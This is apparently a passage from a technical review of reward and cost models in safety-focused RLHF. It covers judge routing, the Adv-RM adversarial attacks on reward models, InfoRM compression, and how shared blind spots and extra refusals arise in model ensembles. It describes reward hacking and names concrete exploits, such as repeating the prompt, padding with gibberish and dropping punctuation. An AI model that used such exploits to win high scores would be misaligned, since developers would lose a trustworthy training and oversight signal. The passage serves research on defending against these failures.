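Overall, routing by uncertainty achieved most of the benefit of using the judge on every pair. On safety, however, it did worse than random routing, probably because the small model was confident about most safety pairs, so few of its safety errors reached DeepSeek-R1. This disadvantage did not appear on another benchmark, RM-Bench, where routing by uncertainty was about one point better than random routing on safety. In both tests, DeepSeek-R1 was less than two points better on safety than the small model, which left little for any routing rule to gain.

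The researchers also used the system in reinforcement learning. Sending 18.3% of comparisons to the judge raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.1% to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when a similar number were sent at random. They did not measure harm. Because the model only compares answers, it can't determine whether any of them is within a cost limit, and it will rank one highest even if all the answers to a prompt are harmful.

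Lee and colleagues' delegated reward is a closer test for harmfulness because it sent a safety judge's uncertain verdicts to a second judge during training. Undetected harm still rose in both runs. However, Lee and colleagues used the judge's probability of harm to decide which verdicts to send, whereas Xu and colleagues measure how unfamiliar the text is. An unfamiliar answer with a 2% probability of harm would go to the second judge under Xu and colleagues' rule but not under Lee and colleagues'. Neither rule would catch a harmful answer that looks familiar and gets a confidently low score.

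### Training on answers that fool the model

Developers can search for a cost model's errors before a policy finds them and add examples of them to the training data. Bukharin and colleagues did this for general reward models with a method called Adv-RM.

The researchers train an attacking policy by rewarding it for answers that the target model scores high and a second reward model scores low. The target's score must also be above the average for the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The second model's score counts 8 to 12 times as much as the target's, which pushes the attacker towards answers that are actually bad. The researchers keep the attacker's answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, and pair each with a good ordinary answer that is labelled as better. They then retrain the target from scratch on the original data plus about 1,000 of these pairs.

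The attacks worked on some of the best reward models of the time. In sampled cases where the target model scored the attacker's answer higher, people agreed that this answer was worse 100% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one gave higher scores to answers with missing punctuation.

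Retraining made the reward models more robust in actual training. Policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack mostly stopped working. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another.

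The benefit barely showed on fixed data. The overall RewardBench score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, and the safety score fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. A developer who relied on this kind of benchmark would have seen little reason to use the method, even though it made training much more stable.

None of these experiments used a harmfulness model. For a cost model, the attacker would look for answers that the target scores as harmless and a second model scores as very harmful. The automatic labels would be much less reliable, because gibberish is nearly always worse than a normal answer, but an answer that only one of two safety models flags may be harmless. In Lee and colleagues' audit, people judged only eight of 60 such answers harmful, so automatic labels would have trained a cost model to treat the other 52 as harmful too. An attacker might find clearer cases, but people would still need to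 check them, as they did when the Safe RLHF team attacked its own policies between rounds.

### Compressing the model's inputs

A reward model can also become easier to game because it picks up details of the text that have little to do with what people prefer. InfoRM limits how much it can pick up. It first turns each answer into a short list of numbers and adds random noise to them, then computes the score from those numbers alone. Training minimises this loss:

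loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ) + η · (information kept about both answers)

The second term measures how far the numbers for each answer depart from a standard bell curve that doesn't depend on the text, and η sets the term's weight. Keeping a feature of the text increases this term, so the model should keep only features that improve its predictions enough to outweigh the increase. This is called an information bottleneck.

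A bottleneck should discard features that predict the label poorly, but it is unlikely to discard a misleading feature that predicts the label well. For example, it would probably keep refusal language, which predicts about 90% of the labels in the guard-model data that Feng and colleagues studied. Varied examples of safe answers address this problem more directly.

The results on fixed data are consistent with this. On held-out harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's data, InfoRM's accuracy was within half a point of an ordinary reward model's for three of the four base models and 2.4 points higher for Llama3-8B. On RewardBench, which differs from the training data, InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate for all four.

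Policies trained against an ordinary reward model got worse late in training. With InfoRM, Miao and colleagues saw no such decline on helpfulness prompts but still saw some on harmlessness prompts, which they say are generally more prone to reward hacking.

They therefore added a penalty on the distance between an answer's compressed representation and those of the starting model's answers. With this penalty, InfoRM led the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by 15 to 35 points on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. When both policies used InfoRM, the new penalty led a KL penalty by only 4 to 12 points. The results are encouraging for a reward model that includes harmlessness, but nobody appears to have tried the method on a separate cost model with a limit. Like the alarm based on the same distances, the penalty would do little against familiar kinds of harm.

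### Shared errors and extra refusals

Most of these repairs depend on another model or person disagreeing with the cost model, so they can't correct a mistake that all of them make. Suppose each of three cost models misses 10% of harmful answers. If their errors are independent, one harmful answer in 1,000 gets past all three. If the three models have half their misses in common, about 50 in 1,000 get past, and adding a fourth model with the same weakness would still leave about 50.

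Real models seem closer to the second case. Hossain and colleagues estimated that three leading language models together provided only as much evidence about harmlessness as 1.4 independent judges. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker searches for disagreement between reward models, so it can't find answers that all of them wrongly score highly. Shared errors also matter more as training continues, because they are the only ones the policy can still exploit after the others are gone. Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other over repeated rounds, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

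Pessimistic cost estimates also produce more false alarms. If each of three models wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and their errors are independent, using the highest of the three estimates wrongly flags about 14%. Independent errors help an ensemble catch harm, but they also increase its false alarms.

Some of those false alarms will turn into refusals. In the earlier example about cleaning products, the useful answer had a reward of 3, and the refusal had a reward of −1 and a cost of −6. Suppose three cost models score the useful answer at −4, −3 and +1 and all score the refusal at −6. The refusal scores higher than the useful answer once λ exceeds 1 if training uses the average cost, and once λ exceeds 0.57 if it uses the highest cost. Developers can counter this with a refusal penalty, but the penalty also encourages the policy to try to answer dangerous requests, where any errors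 that the cost models share will let harmful answers through.
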